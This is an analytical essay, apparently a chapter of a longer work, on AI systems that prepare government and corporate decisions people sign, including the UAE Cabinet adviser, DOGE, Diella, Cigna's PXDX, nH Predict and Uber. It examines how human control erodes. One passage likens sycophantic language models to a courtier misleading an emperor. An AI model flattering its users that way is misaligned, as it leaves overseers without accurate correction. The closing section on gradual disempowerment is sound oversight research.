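Even if the flood system could also release payments by itself, so that the decree-law applied, the law's main safeguards would still work better for a single family than for the rule.

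| Safeguard | Decision on one family | Eligibility rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human review in proportion to risk and autonomy | An official checks each refusal, or perhaps only a sample | The minister reviews the draft, as closely as the Cabinet's regulations require |
| No AI discretion | An official has to judge any claim of hardship | The minister has to choose the rule |
| Disclosure when AI had a substantial role | The family learns that AI helped to prepare the refusal | Probably nobody, since the rule isn't addressed to a particular person |
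| Existing rights to object and appeal | The family can use whatever rights the law already gives it | Useful only if the law already lets somebody challenge the rule |

The disclosure duty explains much of the difference. As Al Bayan describes it, the authority must tell a specific person when AI played a substantial part in preparing a decision or procedure that legally affects that person, subject to limits for secrecy and security. A family could learn that AI had prepared the refusal it received and still not know that AI had also drafted the rule behind it.

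TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities* also lists a duty to assess and classify the risks before and during use. Under that duty, assessors could catch the problem with the flood target if they asked which families a rule leaves out. If they looked only at data security and accuracy, they would probably approve the photograph rule without comment. The Cabinet will write the general regulations, so it will also set the rules for supervising its own AI Advisor.

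### American tools for repealing and drafting rules

In the United States, the best-known plan was to use AI to remove rules. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit of the Trump administration, had built a tool to find federal regulations that the law no longer required. A DOGE presentation proposed eliminating about 100,000 of some 200,000 regulations. According to the same report, the housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks.

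If a lawyer needs an hour to check whether a section is still legally necessary, checking 1,083 sections would take nearly 14 lawyers working full-time for two weeks. A department with fewer lawyers on the task would have to check the sections less carefully or check only some of them. The hour is a guess. A lawyer could surely see at a glance that some sections are obsolete, but others refer to several statutes and would take a day.

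The DOGE tool covers less of the loop than the Emirati plans. It looks for regulations to repeal and helps prepare the repeals, but it doesn't monitor their effects. Repeals can be especially hard to monitor because regulations often require somebody to report data. If a government repealed the rule requiring insurers to report flood policies, the insurance register would go out of date, and the ministries would lose the evidence they needed to see whether the repeal had done harm.

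In this case, it is unusually clear who set the aim. People in the administration wanted to cut regulation by about half, and they built software to find the cuts. Outsiders can dispute that target directly. The target is also a reason to be cautious about the output, since users who want 100,000 repeals will push the tool to find that many.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US transportation department planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini model. An official who starts from an AI draft of a safety rule faces much the same difficulty as the flood minister, because the draft already specifies what the rule covers and which exceptions it allows.

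American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule or repeal, invite public comments, and give reasons that a court can review. This gives people outside the agency a chance to find a mistake before the change takes effect. The process works less well if the agency proposes changes faster than anyone can read them, or if the agency also uses AI to sort the comments.

### Diella, a minister in title

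Albania did nearly the opposite of the UAE, giving an AI system called Diella a grand title with little evidence of power behind it. Diella began as a virtual assistant on the government's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the minister in charge of public procurement in his new cabinet and promised tenders free of corruption. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

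The decree therefore gave parliament a person to question. If Diella had recommended a bad contract, Rama could not have said that the AI was the minister responsible. The Constitutional Court ruled in the case on 8 October 2026, so the decree shows how Albania first assigned responsibility but may not reflect current law.

Diella's ministerial title is poor evidence of its influence over tenders. Knowing whether it writes the conditions that bidders must meet, scores the bids or only answers questions about the procedure would be more useful. If officials could switch it off and award the same contracts to the same companies, it would have no real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. The UAE calls its system only an adviser, but a system that appraises everything on a cabinet's agenda could influence far more decisions than Diella.

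### Who chose the aims, and who can test the results

When AI prepares a decision about one family, a body such as a court or a parliamentary committee can check the decision against the rule. That check is not enough for accountability when AI also drafts the rules and assesses whether they succeed. Accountability then has to cover the people who chose the aims the system uses for both tasks, and somebody outside the system has to be able to test its account of the results.

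A family refused help because it had no photograph could appeal to a tribunal, which might well uphold the refusal because the rule requires one. The official applied the rule correctly, and the minister signed it on the basis of a forecast that proved accurate. To find the mistake, someone would have to ask why the ministers measured how quickly approved households were paid rather than what share of flooded households got help.

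In the UAE, several bodies choose the aims. The Cabinet and the country's leaders set national priorities, people set the parameters for drafting, and each ministry's team chooses indicators for its own transformation. The Regulatory Intelligence Office leads the work of designing, implementing and coordinating the system that links laws to their effects. People still choose the aims, as the secretary-general promised, but these bodies all belong to the executive, which therefore chooses the aims, runs the system and receives its reports.

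An audit office could serve as the forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but it would need more than the system's own records. If auditors compared the flood dashboard with the database behind it, they would confirm that the ministry had paid every approved household on time. They would learn more by picking 400 entitled households at random from the flooded streets, whether or not the ministry had approved them, and asking whether the money came. If the photograph rule had shut out 1,200 of 6,000 entitled households, about 80 of the 400 would say no.

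The auditors would also need permission to rerun the forecast with a different target. They could then tell parliament that one version of the rule pays people in 20 days and leaves out a fifth of the entitled families, while another reaches all of them but takes up to 60 days. Members of parliament don't need to understand the software to choose between those two rules.

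## AI in company decisions that people sign

Companies also have people sign decisions that software has prepared. Leaked records, lawsuits and regulators' investigations have revealed details of some of these arrangements, including how many seconds a reviewer spends on each case. Governments seldom publish such details about their own arrangements.

### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In many US states, one of a health insurer's doctors must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so it used to be cheaper for the insurer Cigna to pay small claims. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna had cut that cost with a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

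PXDX uses a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each illness, and an algorithm flags claims that don't match it. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then reject the flagged claims in batches without opening a patient's file. One former employee said that 50 claims take ten seconds. Internal records for two months of 2022 show more than 300,000 denials at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, Cigna would have needed about 72 doctors working on these claims full time.

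These doctors were in the loop, since they signed the denials. But they were less able to catch errors than the participants in the experiments on automation bias, who had the contradicting evidence in front of them. A doctor who doesn't see the patient's file can't find a medical reason to disagree with the algorithm, even if she distrusts software.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It describes PXDX as a way to pay faster for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and it points out that the review takes place after patients have had their care. Automatic approval is a reasonable use of such a list, because a wrong approval does the patient no financial harm. However, Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the figures, which former doctors said counted only denials.

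One of the denials concerned Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he probably could not have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

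Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, patients would appeal 15,000 of the 300,000 denials, and nobody would ever open the file for the other 285,000.

Cigna's managers had much more control over these denials than the doctors did. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that Cigna would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, save about $2.4 million, and "create a negative customer experience". They added the test, and doctors who signed denials for it were then carrying out a decision that managers had made about thousands of patients at once.

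Two Cigna members later sued the company in California. They argue that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

### Nursing home stays and nH Predict

UnitedHealth, another large insurer, says its doctors do review each case before denying it. In November 2023, patients and their families sued, alleging that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The tool predicts what care a patient will need. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for people in skilled nursing facilities who have Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the public health insurance mainly for older Americans.

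UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's side. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a stay is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. The memorandum describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps coordinators and facilities plan ahead.

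If that is accurate, the arrangement is much better than PXDX, because staff can approve care by themselves but only a doctor who has read the file can deny it. The tool could still have a lot of influence, depending on what leads staff to refer a case. Suppose nH Predict forecasts that a patient will need 14 days, and the coordinator therefore questions the stay on day 14. The doctor may then review the file conscientiously, but if the forecast had been 21 days, no doctor would have looked at the case for another week.

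The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, what its internal AI review board did, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and doctors. The documents go back to 2017, so the patients can compare the company's practice before and after it began using the tool. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* adds that the company must identify the doctors and coordinators involved in denials for 300 members.

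This list of evidence about actual control is close to ideal, since it covers what reviewers had to gain or lose by disagreeing with the software. However, UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, data and rules. The patients' experts can therefore study how people worked with the forecasts, but will find it hard to rerun one to see what would have changed it.

Two statistics about nH Predict are easy to misread. The court cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as the software, so the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed. The other statistic is a "90% error rate", which was circulating online again when *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually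 Stands* (Potter, 2026) reviewed the case. In the patients' complaint, this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be far lower.

The patients' remaining claims rest on their insurance contracts, because federal Medicare law displaced several of their state-law claims. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients argue in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that one measure of their loss is the amount they overpaid for their insurance, a theory that treats human judgement as part of the product they bought. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices a regulator has accepted.

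The central question was still open in May 2026, nearly three years after the patients sued. That month the court reset the timetable for its next major decision, whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected, and gave them until September to submit expert evidence.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Courts in Amsterdam have ruled on whether a company's human review was real. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An Amsterdam court relied on this rule in April 2021 to order Uber to reinstate drivers whom an algorithm had dismissed, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports.

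In a separate case, Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that people had made the decision. It said that software only raised the first suspicion and that two members of its risk team then decided, under internal rules that required them to look beyond the software's output. A lower court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

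The appeal court ruled against Uber because the company had not shown that its human review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court did not establish what the reviewers in Kraków did with a file. It had no examples or figures for cases in which a reviewer contacted a driver after the first warning and then based the decision on their conversation. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three drivers won, and the fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

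It is sensible for a court to look for an interview, since a driver might explain that a closed road caused a detour that looked like fraud. But an interview is only indirect evidence of control, because reviewers who interviewed every driver and then confirmed every suspicion might well pass the same test.

The rulings also give companies like Uber an incentive to add a genuine reviewer, because they may then owe drivers less information about the software, even if the reviewer relies on it heavily. Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court limited drivers' right to an explanation of the algorithm to fully automated decisions. He prefers the broader reading of the Austrian regulator, which has granted a request for an explanation when a decision was not fully automated.

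In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling in the drivers' favour, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that it had deactivated drivers without any human review. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The decision covers 2018 to 2022, and the Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the practice, according to PPC Land (2026).

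Uber is appealing the fine. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. If the fine stands, other companies will have a strong reason to add reviewers. Under the 2023 ruling, they will also need records of what those reviewers contributed.

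In a newer lawsuit, a Dutch foundation accuses Uber of setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically (WIE International, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*). By the foundation's preliminary figures, 48 per cent of the drivers in its Dutch data came to earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. Adding reviewers would do little about these decisions, because nobody can review every ride offer while a passenger waits. People at Uber can only control them through the formula, much as a minister controls flood payments through the eligibility rule.

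### Sorting decisions by risk and ambiguity

Some companies decide in advance which decisions need a person. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from the MIT research centre CISR, draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in 2025 and 2026. It sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how much harm a wrong answer does and how hard it is to reverse). Its main examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company with more than fifty AI agents.

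| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Recommended arrangement | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, while a person watches for patterns | Choosing customer groups for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Set limits in advance; people handle exceptions | Letting an agent upgrade a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI shape the task together; people monitor | Generating ideas for campaigns |
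| Strategic | High | High | People define the problem and learn from the results; AI supports the work in between | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The interviews show how executives think about these choices, but not whether companies using the matrix make better decisions. The centre's member companies also help pay for its research. Still, the matrix has an advantage over the scales of automation because it starts from the decision instead of the software.

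The weak point of the MIT CISR matrix is its definition of risk. It describes high-risk decisions as those with significant financial, operational or reputational impact, meaning impact on the company. By that standard, refusing to pay for a $350 blood test is low risk. The PXDX list also makes the answer look unambiguous, so the matrix would put the refusal among the routine decisions to automate. For a patient with little money, the same refusal might mean skipping the next test. A public body that used the matrix would have to measure the risk to the applicant.

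The strategic category also gives people less control than it appears to. MIT CISR divides a decision into framing, acting and learning, and in strategic decisions people own the framing and the learning. But "acting" includes generating and evaluating the options, so an executive can define the problem, choose from options that AI produced, and still follow the recommendation for the most sensitive kind of decision.

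One NZ, for example, uses fifteen agents to analyse its network data and further agents to coordinate them and combine their findings. One of the company's agents recommends how to manage power use, which involves trade-offs between reliability, cost and customers' experience, and people make the decision. According to Summer Collins, the company's chief AI and data officer, the AI does work that would probably have taken a team of about thirty. MIT CISR also reports that the company has gradually introduced more "closed-loop automation", in which the system acts on its own findings. This is as close to the central role as anything in the study, although only one company acts on the results.

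One NZ deploys no agent without a named business owner who is accountable for the agent's results, a rule that public bodies could copy. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance leader in the AI team developed it and looked after it day to day. The chief financial officer didn't need to understand the agent in detail, because he or she could question a colleague who did. That meets the stricter version of the tracing condition better than an arrangement in which only an outside contractor knows the system's limits.

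### A seat on the board

A few organisations have brought AI into their boardrooms. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, gave a system called SKAI a place on its board in late 2025. It appears on a screen at meetings as a young woman. Dominican Republic Post's *Inside Kazakhstan’s push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article, describes SKAI as the first AI programme with voting rights there. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, announced an AI board observer named Aiden Insight in 2024. An observer can attend and contribute to meetings but has no vote.

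It is unclear which matters SKAI votes on, or whether a court would count its vote if somebody challenged a close resolution. There is also no well-documented case in which either system changed what a board did. As with Diella in Albania, a system's title is weak evidence of its influence.

Even a fully valid vote would rarely change a board's decision. Suppose six people and SKAI sit on a board that decides by simple majority. SKAI's vote changes the result only if the people split three to three, and boards often settle their disagreements before they vote. A tie-breaking vote from SKAI, however, creates a problem that a human director's vote would not. The three directors who supported the resolution can be asked to justify their votes, but they could not have passed it without SKAI. SKAI loses nothing if it is dismissed and cannot be made to pay damages, so the deciding vote does not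 come from an accountable actor in Bovens's sense. The fund could avoid this by making SKAI's vote advisory or by also requiring a majority of the human directors.

SKAI and Aiden Insight, like the UAE Cabinet's AI adviser, could influence far more decisions through analysis than through voting, so an observer can be as powerful as a voting member. The organisation using either system could measure this influence with little effort by having directors write down a provisional view before they see the AI's assessment, then comparing those notes with the final votes.

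A board seat alone doesn't give AI a central role. Samruk-Kazyna and International Holding Company each own many businesses, so AI's role would become central if it drafted the investment plan or performance targets that all those businesses followed and the board merely approved them.

### Owners, customers and citizens

If a board followed bad advice from AI, the directors would answer mainly to the company and its owners, because directors generally owe their duties to the company itself. *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit* (Potter, 2026) describes a lawsuit based on such duties, though it doesn't involve nH Predict. A Swedish asset manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund are suing UnitedHealth's leaders on the company's behalf. They claim the leaders breached their duties and cost the company money. Because the alleged injury is to the company, any money recovered goes to it.

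Patients have no part in that kind of lawsuit, and their interests can conflict with the owners'. Saving $2.4 million a year would be quite a good reason for a Cigna director to give a shareholder for putting the nerve test on the PXDX list, but a poor one to give a patient whose claim was refused. The patient has to rely on his contract, insurance regulation and the appeal process, so the requirement that a doctor review each denial matters a great deal to him.

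A minister owes duties more directly to the people affected. If she refused thousands of flood families after 1.2 seconds on each, she could not defend herself in parliament by citing only the money saved. Public bodies also often have to give reasons to the people they refuse, and a court can examine whether those reasons are sound. An official who signs without opening the file may have no reasons to give except the software's, which is a legal weakness for a public body even when the decision is correct. A company may have no duty to give reasons unless a regulator or its own contract imposes one.

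Companies face a pressure that ministries don't, because customers can sometimes leave. One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and competition is one obvious reason to care. But leaving works only if the customer knows what is wrong and has somewhere to go. Van Terheyden's denial letter did not mention PXDX, and his insurance came through his employer. A patient whose nursing care ends on Friday doesn't have time to find another insurer. Leaving also doesn't help a suspended Uber driver, who wants to get back onto the platform.

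Citizens are usually even worse off, because they can't take their case elsewhere. An asylum seeker can apply only to the Home Office, and a flooded household only to its own country's relief fund. Medicare Advantage patients fall in between, since they can change plans at certain times of year but receive a public benefit through a private company. They can also sue for breach of contract, and in the nH Predict case that claim, rather than a public duty to give reasons, may finally reveal how the company made its decisions.

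The public bears the losses of a state-owned company without having a shareholder's powers. The Kazakh state owns Samruk-Kazyna, so the public ultimately loses money if SKAI's analysis leads the board into a bad investment. Citizens can't sell their share of the fund, and they depend on the government, as shareholder, to ask the directors why they followed the advice.

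## When preparing a decision amounts to making it

A minister who signs what others have prepared keeps the legal right to refuse. She may still lose control of the decision, even if nobody breaks a rule or takes a power away from her. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Whoever selects the evidence and the options limits what she can decide.
2. Checking prepared work takes longer than approving it.
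3. As decisions become faster and more numerous, she can check a smaller share of them.
4. Approval therefore becomes routine, and she no longer determines the result.

Steps 1 to 3 are plausible descriptions of how offices work, but the conclusion in step 4 doesn't always follow from them.

### Deciding what reaches the minister

Political scientists were arguing about step 1 in the early 1960s. Robert Dahl had studied who governed New Haven, Connecticut, and roughly measured influence by how often someone got a policy started or vetoed somebody else's. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected in *Two Faces of Power* that this measure misses people who keep an issue from coming up. Dahl had concluded that a citizens' commission had almost no power because it had never vetoed anything the mayor proposed. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the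 mayor proposed nothing it would dislike.

The same doubt applies to a cabinet with an AI adviser, like the UAE's. Suppose the adviser always gives low marks to spending proposals whose benefits are hard to forecast. After a year or so, ministries stop submitting them. The minutes then record no rejections, so anyone who counts rejections will conclude that the adviser has little influence.

Bachrach and Baratz add that people can dominate a town without being aware of it, because nobody has seriously challenged them. This kind of power doesn't require a plot, which makes the idea easier to apply to software. But the dominant groups they had in mind benefit from a narrow agenda. A drafting program may have no interests, so a narrow agenda might benefit whoever configured it, or nobody.

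Selecting the options can matter more than choosing among them. If there are 20 workable rules for flood relief and the system shows the minister three, it has eliminated 17 and left her to eliminate two. She can ask for a fourth option, but she needs some idea of what is missing.

A longer list of options may not help much. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that people can have plenty of options and still not "opt", because a system has already shaped which futures look realistic or responsible. Ji borrows the term from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she confronts a major, partly irreversible choice and understands what it rules out. The paper makes a philosophical argument without measurements, and it is mainly about life choices, such as a student who picks computer science because AI makes it look valuable,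 just as AI is changing the field's entry-level jobs.

Ji also uses Ullmann-Margalit's idea of drift, in which someone becomes committed through small steps without noticing. The idea applies quite well to governments. Three ministers who sign one amendment after another to a relief scheme may never decide whether the state should keep paying to rebuild homes on a flood plain.

### Lessons from the emperor's secretaries

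In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) looks for precedents in imperial China and distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information needed to govern. Emperors kept the right to decide, but much of the capacity moved to the people who handled their documents. Niu describes three ways this happened.

The idea of *routing capture* comes from the Tang dynasty. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs ended up deciding which reports the emperor saw first. They didn't always need to falsify reports to influence his decisions, because a famine report that reached him after he had approved a military campaign couldn't affect that approval. Niu compares this to software that retrieves and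 ranks documents for an official.

An example of *default bias* comes from the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister to take all executive power himself, which left more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each document. The emperor could accept a draft with a stroke of his red brush, but had to work out another reply if he rejected it.

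Niu draws the *verification gap* from an episode at the Qin court, where the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted. The name is slightly odd, because the emperor could see the deer himself. With the prosecutions, he lost officials who would tell him the truth about things he couldn't see.

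Niu likens the Qin episode to language models that learn from human ratings to agree with their users. The comparison is loose, because a model that tells the minister what she wants to hear leaves her without a correction she needed but doesn't replace her aims with different ones. Officials who privately doubt a system their minister has praised in public are a closer match.

Niu chose these episodes because each isolates one mechanism. They show that control can shift in these ways without a change in formal authority, but they can't show how often this happens.

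### The time it takes to check

Steps 2 and 3 can be put into a formula. Suppose a minister's office has H hours a week for n decisions. Approving one takes a hours and checking one takes c hours. The share of decisions that the office can check is

s = (H − na) / (n(c − a))

Suppose the office has 40 hours a week, and each decision takes two hours to check or three minutes to approve without checking. With 20 decisions a week, it can check them all. With 100 it can check 18 per cent, and with 400 less than 3 per cent. At 800, approving them without any checks takes the whole week. If AI drafting helps a ministry produce five times as many proposals, the office can go from checking everything to checking less than a fifth, even though nobody decided to relax the standard.

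Step 2 has exceptions. Anyone can quickly check a sum or a reference to a single document, and good software makes its sources easy to open. A second AI system might also do the checking in minutes, though the minister would then depend on that system too.

With some systems, more time wouldn't be enough. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) describes Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but can't find anything without the software. Danaher uses *algocracy* as a neutral term for a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data for decisions, and so structure and constrain what people can do.

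Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the room for both. He thinks citizens must be able to examine the factors that produce a system's results, as well as know its general purpose. A minister who knows only that a budget split is supposed to minimise hardship is in much the same position as the warehouse worker. Still, Danaher doesn't want governments to give up these systems entirely, because they may catch more tax evasion and may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do.

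Step 4 doesn't follow for decisions that come in large numbers. An office that checks 18 out of 100 drafts at random can estimate roughly how often they are wrong and can send back the whole batch. It then controls the process without reading most of the cases. Deferring also doesn't always mean losing control. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, whether a person loses control depends on whether deference distorts her view of reality, her value judgements or her actions.

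The argument is much stronger for a single rule or budget, because there is no batch to sample. If neither the minister nor anyone she can question has checked the draft, her signature adds very little.

### What a quiet record means

If other people or systems prepare the decisions, they may also deal with the mistakes before anyone outside hears of them. Niu looks for signs of this in ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The data on failures come from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from news reports and other public sources. The United Nations' Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far governments have put their services online. Each estimate compares a country with itself in other years and allows for a steady trend over time.

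| Outcome | Government measure, one year earlier | Estimate (standard error) | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded AI incident, linear model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| Any recorded AI incident, logit model | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 |
| Incidents per million people (log) | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |
| Concentration of AI talent (log) | Education and skills | +0.492 (0.261) | 80 |

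In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 in the index goes with a 10-percentage-point lower chance that the database records any incident in that country the following year. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only ten countries, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 21 points lower to 1 point higher. In the logit model, which has to leave out four countries where the outcome never varied, the same rise goes with about 47 per cent lower odds of a recorded incident. That result is narrowly significant at the 5 per cent level, but six countries are too few to make the test reliable.

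The measures also match the theory only loosely. The index covers online services, not AI that drafts decisions, and the database includes failures of company products. The UN publishes the index every two years, so about half of the yearly values can't be new measurements. Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe", which seems right.

Even a precise estimate would not show whether AI systems were failing less often or a smaller share of their failures was becoming public. Suppose a country's AI systems fail 20 times a year, and each failure has a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance of at least one recorded incident is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If better systems halve the number of failures, the chance falls to 40 per cent. It also falls to 40 per cent if the systems fail just as often but officials settle complaints quietly, so that each failure has only a 2.5 per cent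 chance of becoming public.

Niu accepts that the data can't rule out safer systems, but leans towards lower visibility as the explanation, partly because digitisation had no clear relation to the number of incidents per head. That result doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because in the example the expected number of recorded incidents falls from 1 to 0.5 under both.

The case studies are more persuasive. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove that they didn't owe the money. The Netherlands had the childcare benefits scandal. Both countries scored very highly on digital government, and in both the harm built up for a long time before it became a national issue. So the absence of a scandal doesn't rule out serious harm. But in both cases the harm eventually became public, and governments whose systems really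 did improve have no scandal to study.

An audit office could tell the explanations apart by re-deciding a random sample of closed cases each year, as with the flood files. If the error rate fell along with the number of public reports, the systems would probably be improving, but if it stayed level while the reports fell, failures would be getting harder to see.

### Civil servants have always prepared decisions

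An experienced official might find this familiar, because ministers have long signed drafts they couldn't check and chosen from short lists they didn't compile. Under the Carltona principle, officials can even decide in a minister's name. Danaher considers the similar objection that people already defer to experts. He answers that this deference is a compromise we should improve on if we can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This is a fair reason not to be complacent, but it doesn't show that software is a worse adviser than a civil servant.

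When many offices share a system, they are more likely to make the same mistake together. Suppose three ministries each have their own drafting team, and each team has a one-in-ten chance of leaving out tenants. If the teams work independently, all three leave out tenants only once in a thousand times. If one system with the same one-in-ten chance drafts for all three, all three rules leave out tenants one time in ten. The average number of mistakes is the same, but with separate teams, at least one ministry's rule usually includes tenants, and its officials can ask the others why theirs don't. Real civil servants are less independent than this, since many have similar training and follow the same guidance. An advantage of a shared system is that one correction fixes all three rules.

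Advice can also become less diverse within a ministry. When a finance official and a housing official disagree, the minister learns something, because they have different information and different things to lose. She can ask a single model to argue both sides, and it may do so very well. But, as with the UAE Cabinet's 32 advisers, she learns less when the two sides agree than she would if the two officials did.

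The third difference is that nobody can put the software under oath. A parliamentary committee can ask a civil servant why she dropped an option, compare her answer with her emails, and punish her for lying. A language model will also produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not match how the draft came about, and the committee cannot punish the model if it is false. Investigators can, however, run the software again with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a witness, if somebody has kept the original version and inputs. They can also question the people who built it, but Danaher warns that this may not help much, because programmers often build new algorithms on top of older ones and no individual may understand the whole.

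Britain's monarchy shows why the ability to question someone matters. Every act of Parliament needs royal assent, and no monarch has refused it since 1708, so the monarch has formal authority without control. Monarchs lost that control openly, through a civil war and the removal of a king. Few people worry about the arrangement, because the ministers who gained control of legislation also had to answer for it. When control moves from a minister to a drafting system, the system has no such duty.

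### Ministers still set the aims

A minister could leave the wording of a rule to software and still decide what the rule is for. Chin and colleagues support part of this objection, arguing that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one, just as a director who doesn't choose the office furniture still runs the company. But they add that the lower-level goals have to match the higher ones.

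The trouble usually starts when someone turns an aim into numbers. The rule that made photographs compulsory for flood relief, for example, pays 100 per cent of approved households on time but reaches only 80 per cent of those entitled. The older rule pays 75 per cent on time and reaches everyone entitled. The minister says that speed and coverage both matter, and an analyst gives each a weight of 50 per cent. The photograph rule scores 90 and the older rule 87.5. With 40 per cent on speed and 60 per cent on coverage, the older rule wins by 90 to 88. Both sets of weights fit what the minister said, so her aim didn't determine which rule scored higher.

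Niu cites a widely used algorithm in American health care that was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest medical needs and used the cost of their care as a stand-in for need. It therefore gave too low a priority to Black patients, who were sicker than white patients with the same score. Nobody had changed the aim, and the problem stayed largely invisible until outside researchers examined the choice of measure.

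In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026), the management professor Michael Santoro imagines a platform that coordinates a city's traffic, energy, policing and budgets. The city lets it set intermediate objectives. Investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrols increase where officers have recorded more incidents, which leads them to record still more. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the platform weighed one aim against another. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible results when people made the important choices earlier, in the design.

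The example is hypothetical, and a city council could do much the same damage with a spreadsheet. But the example shows when the objection holds. The minister still controls the aim if there are two weights and she sets them herself after seeing which rule wins under each. If the system adjusts dozens of weights as it runs, she has approved only a general direction.

### Switching the system off

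A government can usually cancel a contract, but whether people keep the final say depends on who is left to do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect AI to take over a task, employers have less reason to train staff for it and individuals less reason to learn it. Skills therefore start to decline before the software can do the job, which makes the handover more likely.

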